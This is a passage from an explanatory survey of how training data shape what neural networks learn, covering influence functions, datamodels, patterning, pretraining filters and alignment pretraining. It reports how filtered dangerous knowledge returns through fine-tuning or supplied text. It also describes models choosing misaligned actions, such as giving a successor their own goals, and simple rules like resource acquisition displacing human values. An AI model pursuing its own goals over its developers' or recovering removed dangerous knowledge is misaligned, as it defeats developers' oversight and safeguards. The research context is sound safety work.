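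Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of the openly available Pythia models with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from some outliers, training was highly consistent across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. The predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

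*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that average benchmark scores differed little between its three baseline runs at 3 billion parameters, which scored 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. It also tests whether training on artificial data first improves grammar. The measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

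Averages can hide large differences between training runs in particular skills. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, runs with different random seeds split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that Pythia models acquire some skills suddenly when they learn the attention patterns a task requires, and that the timing depends on chance. It also cites evidence that larger models are more likely to succeed.

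Seeds can still matter when the chance of success is higher. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models from ten pretraining seeds on facts about invented people, cities and countries. Each question in the OOD test required combining two of these facts. For the people in these questions, the models had seen each fact but never the combination. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The larger models did better, but the gap between the best and worst seeds more than doubled. Training the worst of the smaller models to imitate a strong seed's internal representation raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%. Much of its weakness therefore came from what it had learned in pretraining.

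These models are all far smaller than today's leading systems, and it would be very expensive to pretrain a leading system more than once. The results suggest that more scale and data make average behaviour more repeatable, but they give less reason to expect this for rare features or for skills that depend on one particular mechanism.

The training data largely determine how a model behaves on familiar inputs, and they make some rules more likely than others on unfamiliar ones. Chance matters most when the data support competing rules about equally. Designers can check for this by training several copies of a model with different random seeds. If the copies disagree on unfamiliar inputs, the data do not determine which rule the model learns. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every copy may have learned the same wrong rule, as the CoinRun agents did.

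## Calculating which training data produce a desired mechanism

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly used their judgement to choose changes to the data, such as adding a few counterexamples, and then trained networks to see the effect. A designer would prefer to calculate the right change before training, which requires a measure of how each training example affects the trained network and a way to solve for the mix of examples that would have the desired effect.

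### The effect of one example

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. Cook and Weisberg used them in 1980 to find influential cases in statistical regression, and Koh and Liang applied them to machine learning in 2017. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that minimise the average loss on $n$ training examples. Adding $\epsilon$ times the loss on example $z$ to this average moves the minimum slightly. The gradient is zero at the minimum both before and after the move, so the weights must change at the rate

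$$\left.\frac{d\hat w}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat w),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a test example $z'$ then changes at the rate

$$I(z,z') = -\nabla\ell(z',\hat w)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat w).$$

Removing $z$ from the training set corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The formula can be checked on the mean of 100 numbers, which is the value $w$ that minimises the average of $(w-x)^2/2$. If the mean is 10 and one of the numbers is 30, the formula gives an estimated drop in the mean of 0.200 when the 30 is removed, and the actual drop is 0.202.

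The formula is hard to apply to large networks. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Many changes to the weights also leave the loss the same, so the Hessian has no inverse.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, avoided the Hessian by retraining. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded every classifier's margin, which here means its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of images in the training subset $S'$:

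$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j \in S'} \theta_j$$

The coefficient $\theta_j$ estimates how much training image $j$ helps or hurts the model's prediction on that test image. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, since most training images should have little effect on the prediction for any one test image.

A sum of separate contributions describes the result of training surprisingly well, given how complicated training is. On new random subsets, the correlation between the predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to choose which training images to remove. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images, a different set for each test image, was enough to make networks misclassify the test image. Mislabelling 35 training images had the same effect.

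The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so the 300,000 classifiers needed about 59 days of processor time, even though the network and dataset were small. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, notes that this kind of regression recovers the best linear datamodel given enough trained networks, but that training them takes a lot of computation.

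### Attribution decay

Removing 200 well-chosen images can change a classifier's answer, but removing one image usually has much less effect. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that a single training image has less effect on a diffusion model's output as the training set grows, which they call attribution decay. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image in many small steps. For each generated image, they calculated what the model would have produced from the same noise if its training set had lacked one image, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original image to the most different alternative.

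Retraining a model for every omission would have taken too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built each generator from components trained separately on different subsets of the data, and averaged the components' outputs. To remove an image, they switched off every component that had trained on it. Each image trained a different combination of components, so removing one image never completely removes another. In principle, 20 components are enough for their largest dataset, which has 162,770 images, because there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 components out of 20.

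They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. The average counterfactual radius fell roughly as a power of training set size, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 when they compared images pixel by pixel and 0.59 when they compared them by meaning. One generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match in the training set was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

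The decay also appeared when Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 images, so the unusual architecture doesn't seem to be the cause. It persisted when every omission removed the same share of the data, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

Dai and Gifford suspect that the features a model needs recur in many training images, so the remaining images can supply whatever one image would have contributed. Each omission removed only one image, one person's pictures, one artist's works or, in the test with a fixed share, one of 96 random groups of images, so larger parts of the data can still matter. As an exception, large commercial models produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether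 large language models show the same decay. If Dai and Gifford are right about the cause, a designer who wants to change what a network learns will usually have to adjust many examples together.

### The inverse problem

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ask which training data would make a model generalise in a desired way. They call the search for such data "patterning" and describe it as the dual of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Their method aims to control the network's internal mechanism, because networks with different mechanisms can give identical answers to every familiar input.

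To calculate anything, they need numbers that describe the mechanism and change smoothly with the data. They take these from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. In this theory, learning from $n$ examples gives a posterior, a probability distribution over weights:

$$p(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}$$

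Here $L(w)$ is the loss and $\varphi(w)$ is the prior, the probability of each weight setting before seeing any data. The posterior assigns more probability to solutions with low loss and to solutions that occupy a large volume, meaning that many nearby weight settings have nearly the same loss.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. Let $\text{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a solution $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. The LLC is

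$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\text{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

It is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as close to the solution's loss. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, one that needs less precise weights. For a model with two weights, three possible losses near a solution at zero give:

| Loss near the solution | Volume within $\epsilon$ | LLC |
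|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | proportional to $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4$ | proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, the second weight has no effect on the loss. If all $d$ weights affect the loss the way both do in the first row, the LLC is $d/2$. Neural networks usually have a much lower LLC, because many of their weights can change together without affecting the output. The LLC also depends on the data, since the same network has a different loss on different data.

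### Trading loss against complexity

For large $n$, the posterior probability of the region around a solution satisfies

$$-\log p \approx nL + \lambda\log n + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every solution and smaller terms are left out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this formula to show that a posterior can prefer a simple but less accurate solution to a complex and more accurate one. Suppose that the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its LLC is lower by 50. The log-odds in its favour are then

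$$\log\frac{p_{\text{simple}}}{p_{\text{complex}}} \approx -0.001\,n + 50\ln n.$$

| Training examples | Penalty for higher loss | Advantage of lower LLC | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | +461 | +451 |
| 100,000 | −100 | +576 | +476 |
| 670,000 | −670 | +671 | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000 | +691 | −309 |

The posterior favours the simple solution until there are about 670,000 examples. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, adding data even strengthens this preference slightly. The intended solution can therefore be the most accurate one on a dataset that is still too small for Bayesian learning to favour it.

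When two solutions have the same loss, only their LLC terms differ, and the solution with the lower LLC is favoured by a factor of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the LLCs. A designer can therefore intervene by finding data that raise the LLC of the unwanted solution without raising that of the desired one.

### Susceptibilities

To find such data, Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*. A susceptibility is how much a measured property of a trained model responds to a small change in the data distribution. Let $\phi(w)$ be the property and $\langle\phi\rangle$ its average over the posterior. Mix a small share $h$ of some other distribution $q'$ into the training distribution $q$, so that $q_h = (1-h)q + hq'$. The susceptibility is

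$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L],$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss on $q'$ minus the loss on $q$, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the posterior favours low loss.

The covariance lets researchers estimate the derivative without retraining the network. Mixing in the new data multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, so settings that do well on the new data become more probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ rises. To sample nearby settings, researchers start from the trained weights and take many small steps of gradient descent with added noise. They record $\phi$ and the losses at each setting and compute the covariance.

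When $q'$ consists of a single example $z$, the result is that example's own susceptibility,

$$\chi_z = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell_z - L].$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on a test example, this is closely related to a Bayesian version of the influence function, which doesn't require inverting the Hessian. But $\phi$ can also describe a part of the network. Baker and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when only one attention head's weights vary. If changes that make a head worse overall also make a particular word less probable, the head probably helps predict that word.

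### Solving for the data

Suppose there are $k$ properties and $m$ training examples. Their susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns. If $dh$ lists a small change in how much each example counts, then the change in the properties is, up to a constant factor,

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

The designer knows the desired $d\mu$ and needs to find $dh$. With far more examples than properties, there are usually many answers, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, using the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$:

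$$dh = \chi^\dagger d\mu, \qquad \chi^\dagger = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}$$

(This expression for $\chi^\dagger$ assumes that no row of $\chi$ is a combination of the others.) Consider two properties, A and B, and three examples:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Effect on B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The formula gives $dh = (-0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ for lowering A by 0.1 and raising B by 0.1, so example 1 should count less and example 2 more. Example 3 stays the same because it affects A and B equally and can't change the difference between them.

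Some targets are out of reach. If every example affected A and B equally, no reweighting of these examples could raise one and lower the other. The general rule comes from writing the matrix as $\chi = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, its singular value decomposition. Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the data, $u_i$ is the combination of properties that responds to it, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. The solution becomes

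$$dh = \sum_{i:\,\sigma_i>0}\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,(u_i\cdot d\mu)\,v_i.$$

If the target is orthogonal to every $u_i$ with $\sigma_i > 0$, then $dh = 0$, and to first order no reweighting of the available data can move the network towards it. A target that depends on a weak response (small $\sigma_i$) is reachable in theory but requires a large change in the data, and the linear formula may not hold for a change that large.

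### Suppressing and strengthening a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, a mechanism that lets a transformer continue a sequence from earlier in its input. If the text contains "the cat" and later another "the", the circuit raises the probability that "cat" comes next. The circuit needs attention heads in two layers. At each position, a head in the first layer records the preceding word. A head in the second layer then attends to the position after the earlier "the" and copies the word there.

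The model was a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. Baker and colleagues had found that the second-strongest pattern in its susceptibilities separated the induction circuit from other heads, and also separated repeated pairs of words from other text. Wang and Murfet weighted each token (a word or word fragment) in the loss according to its score on this pattern. They gave tokens with strong scores for repetition 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, and trained four models with each weighting.

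With a weight of 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. Weights of 2 and 4 made it form earlier and match repeated sequences more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. All the reweighted models predicted ordinary text less well than the baseline, and those with a weight of 0 had the highest loss.

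This shows that the susceptibilities pick out data that matter for the circuit, but not that a designer needs them to find those data. Anyone who knew about the circuit could have searched the text for repeated pairs, which would probably have found many of the same tokens. The measurement also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

### Choosing between counting and nesting

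The parenthesis task is a harder test. A model can fit the training data either by counting parentheses or by checking that they nest. Wang and Murfet used only strings that both rules classify identically, so it is not obvious which strings would produce the desired rule. They started from 30 of the models that Li and colleagues had trained and measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings. They then averaged these over the three models closest to the nesting rule and the three closest to the counting rule.

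Let $\chi^N$ and $\chi^C$ be the rows of susceptibilities for nesting and counting. To favour nesting, the target is to lower its LLC and raise the LLC of counting. If the two rows have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the pseudoinverse formula reduces to

$$dh \propto \chi^C - \chi^N.$$

Strings that make counting more complex than nesting should therefore count more. To favour counting, the designer reverses the sign.

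Two kinds of string stood out in the calculation. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, would nest correctly without their last two closing parentheses. Adding them to the training data should raise the LLC of nesting and push models towards counting. "Almost equal" strings, such as `)))(`, have two more of one kind of parenthesis than the other, and their running total of opening minus closing parentheses is mostly negative. Adding these should push models towards nesting.

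Wang and Murfet made one new dataset with many more strings of the first kind and another with many more of the second. They trained 100 models on each dataset and measured accuracy on the strings on which the two rules disagree, where the counting rule scores 0 and the nesting rule scores 1.

| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
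| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the predicted direction, and after the first, all 100 models learned to count. Someone relying on intuition might well have predicted the opposite, since strings that nearly nest seem like good practice for learning to check nesting. The second change was less effective even though it replaced more of the data. Wang and Murfet attribute this to almost nested strings being rarer than almost equal ones. About 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so the original data already included more almost equal strings.

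The second change also worked differently than they had intended. They had chosen almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of counting, but the LLCs they measured on the new dataset had fallen for both kinds of model, and much further for the nesting models. Nesting gained because it had become simpler, not because counting had become more complex. They still got the outcome they wanted, but the unintended cause weakens the claim that the method can control a network through a chosen mechanism.

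Wang and Murfet also needed models that had already learned each rule, because they measured susceptibilities at both solutions. A designer who has never trained a model with the desired mechanism can't use this version of the method.

### Small changes and gradient descent

The equation $d\mu = \chi\,dh$ holds exactly only for infinitesimal changes in the data. Deleting a class of tokens from the loss and replacing a third or more of the negative examples are both large changes. Wang and Murfet suggest that the size of these changes may explain why the LLC of counting moved in the wrong direction, and say it is still unclear when the linear approximation stops being accurate.

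The theory also describes a Bayesian posterior, while networks learn by gradient descent. Gradient descent may find the solutions the posterior favours, but Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence for it from an experiment by Carroll and colleagues. Transformers in that experiment first approached a simple general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training data. As $n$ grew, a posterior would make the same change.

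The parenthesis results suggest that the posterior only loosely matches what trained models learn. Both rules fit all 200,000 examples in the original dataset. If their LLCs differed by just 1, the posterior would favour the simpler rule by a factor of roughly 200,000, and nearly every model should learn it. Yet models trained on those data with different seeds learned different rules. The LLC therefore seems more useful for predicting whether a change in the data will make a rule more or less common than for predicting what share of models will learn it.

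### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

All demonstrations of patterning used small models until September 2026, when *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In open datasets of such pairs, the response marked as better is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time, so length is a shortcut feature.

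Wang and colleagues measured the shortcut with RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect responses in different styles. On its Easy split, the correct response is longer or has more formatting than the incorrect one. The Hard split reverses this, and the Normal split pairs responses of the same style. They used the losses on the three splits as the properties to change, with a target that raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, swapped the better and worse responses in the pairs with negative weights (about 5%), and retrained the model. A second, finer target set the loss on each split separately for five kinds of prompt, such as chat and code.

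| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

The three-part target raised accuracy on the Hard split by 14.2 points but left overall accuracy about the same, because the model did worse on the Easy split. Much of the gain came from chat, where Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while accuracy on code hardly changed. Reweighting by length alone did far worse than patterning. Without recalculation, the patterning weights also worked on models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a model from another family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about one network.

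One serious side effect was a drop in accuracy on safe questions that a chatbot should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy split. Each of these questions is paired with a correct response, which is a full answer, and an incorrect one, which is usually a much shorter refusal, so a model that stops favouring length can end up favouring refusals. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal, and confirmed this by experiment. Tracing a side effect to particular examples is much harder when a designer has changed the data by intuition.

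The study shows that the calculation is practical for a fairly large model, but it gives weaker evidence that designers can choose a mechanism. Wang and colleagues targeted a set of benchmark losses and measured success mainly on the same benchmark. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark they had consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the three-part target and 4.3 points with the fifteen-part one. The changes were also too large for the linear theory to guarantee the result, so they tuned the strength of the reweighting by trial and error. They note that a good estimate of $\chi$ doesn't ensure a good estimate of its pseudoinverse, on which all the weights depend.

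### Whether alignment needs this science

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued for this kind of research in 2025, before these experiments. Most methods for alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a person wants, work by changing the training data. They argue that developers therefore need to understand what such changes do inside a network.

Their main worry is that the tradeoff between loss and complexity might lead training to settle on a simple approximation of human values, even if the data were flawless. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so representing them accurately may take a complex solution. A simpler rule that agrees with those values on most of the training data could have a slightly higher loss but a much lower LLC. Some simple rules could also be dangerous. Acquiring resources, for example, is useful for many goals,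 so it is likely to recur throughout the data. Tests on familiar inputs might miss the problem because the simpler rule and the accurate solution would seldom disagree there.

This argument is a reason for concern more than a prediction. Nobody has measured the LLC of an "aligned" solution or shown that it is higher than a misaligned one's, and the argument assumes that gradient descent behaves somewhat like a Bayesian posterior.

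One opposing view is that trial and error is enough. Machine learning has advanced a long way with little theory of how networks generalise, and alignment methods might keep improving in the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of steam engines. Early engineers relied on trial and error, but accidents at higher pressures and temperatures led to government investigations, and making the engines safe came to require a theory of heat. The analogy is reasonable for systems that operate far outside the conditions in which they were tested. It also suggests that people may build and use a technology for decades before they understand the theory behind it.

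The other opposing view is that networks are too complicated to understand in this way, so effort should go into safeguards during use and into policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models with fairly simple tools. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the deep interior of a star seems at first the least accessible region of the universe, but that the goal was to bring a theory of it into contact with observation. They concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

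## Adding and removing documents in language model pretraining

Wang and colleagues calculated a separate weight for each of their reward model's training examples. A language model's pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so developers usually select documents by topic instead. They remove most of the text about one subject, such as biological weapons, or add many documents about another.

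### How a pretraining filter works

A filter scores each document and removes those that score above a threshold. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one for dual-use biology, which is knowledge that can help both medicine and weapons development:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on such topics and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched the whole corpus for these terms. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the corpus.
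3. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain dangerous knowledge. The filter removed those above the threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, because it processed only the documents that the word search had flagged.

Every classifier threshold causes some mistakes. Suppose that 1% of 100 million documents are harmful, and that a classifier flags 90% of the harmful documents and 2% of the harmless ones. Removing the flagged documents takes out 900,000 harmful documents and 1.98 million harmless ones, and leaves 100,000 harmful ones in the data. More than two thirds of the removed documents are harmless, even though the classifier labels about 98% of all documents correctly. A higher threshold would keep more of the harmless documents, but also more of the harmful ones.

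O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document that the word search had flagged, without using the classifier, which cut 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. On questions about dual-use biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test, because always picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

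The classifier that scores best on test documents does not always make the best filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic compared six classifiers for finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). A large language model with written instructions scored highest on synthetic test documents, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. When they used it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the filter stopped working, and the trained model did slightly better on questions about weapons than it would have without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, so the filter may have failed because of distribution shift.

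Filtering with the smaller classifier alone reduced accuracy on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so this removed a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge at the chosen threshold. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

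A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve nearby subjects such as biology.

To label the tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

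The study tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In both, the model is not trained to predict these tokens, but loss masking leaves them in the text, while removal replaces them with a placeholder. In "The clinic opened in 1962 and treats leishmaniasis", a model trained with loss masking can still read "leishmaniasis" and use it to predict what follows, while a model trained with removal sees only the placeholder.

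Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about 1/30. Their training runs spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the 1/7,000 estimate presumably relies on extending a trend beyond the models they trained. The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in more distant subjects.

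Even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A designer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, because a large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left. However, this reduces performance in all areas.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that knows little about medicine can learn to refuse medical questions. Models trained with token removal refused them twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the method gives developers only coarse control over what a model refuses. Linear probes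 on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train a model to refuse questions about one but answer questions about the other.

### How removed knowledge returns

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further on the subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of dual-use biology text. Their filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal response to dangerous text, and it quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia. But 300 million tokens is a modest amount for anyone equipped to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues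 think an attacker may find collecting good data harder than the fine-tuning itself.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. To regain its medical knowledge, their document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added steps during pretraining that deliberately worsen the model's predictions of medical text. At 1 billion parameters, to match an unfiltered model, theirs needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning as one that had only undergone filtering. The protection may also depend on the domain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that later training reversed filtering relatively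 easily in models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

Users can also get around filtering without fine-tuning, by supplying the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models summaries of biology papers along with questions about them, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. A model that can search the web could find such text itself.

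A model may also infer a missing fact from the remaining data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. This is easier than recovering a whole censored subject, because the model already knew about Paris and only had to identify it from the distances. Still, the result shows that a filter can miss information that no single document contains.

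*Under the Influence* (2026) compares the effects of removing grammatical examples and factual text from training data. Filtering out examples of a grammatical construction usually reduced accuracy on it to chance or below in the models with more training data. Filtering out text that supported particular facts had much less effect. A model trained on web text lost 52 facts, and one trained on Wikipedia lost 261. These small numbers are hard to interpret because the models had learned few facts to begin with. The Wikipedia model correctly answered only 13.4% of the full set of 7,731 questions.

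O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and that even aggressive filtering will stop being enough as models improve. Some developers do much more limited filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Anthropic has been researching an alternative to filtering called GRAM but has not applied it to any Claude model. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

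### Why toxic text can make a model easier to control

Developers often filter out toxic text, such as insults and slurs, but including some of it can make toxicity easier to suppress later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to test prompts.

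| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. Steering, which had the largest effect, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more than strong steering of the clean model, and worsened predictions of ordinary text less (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88). When more than 10% of the data came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the clean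 model.

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with another feature. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may be close to that of some common, harmless feature, and steering the model away from toxicity would then disrupt the harmless feature too. Adding more toxic text to the training data should give toxicity a more separate direction.

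Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, and a rare feature became less entangled as they added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, linear probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average when the model had trained on 4chan posts. Probes on more of the attention heads were highly accurate, which matters because steering changes only the 30 best heads. These results fit the proposed mechanism but don't establish it, and Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B itself.

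This seems to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works differently for knowledge and for propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources, but a model can write something toxic without any special knowledge, by combining words it has seen in harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

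### Adding documents about AI behaviour

Pretraining data also include many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, and a model may learn from them how an AI assistant is likely to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

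Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could give it either the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

| Pretraining data | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
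|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

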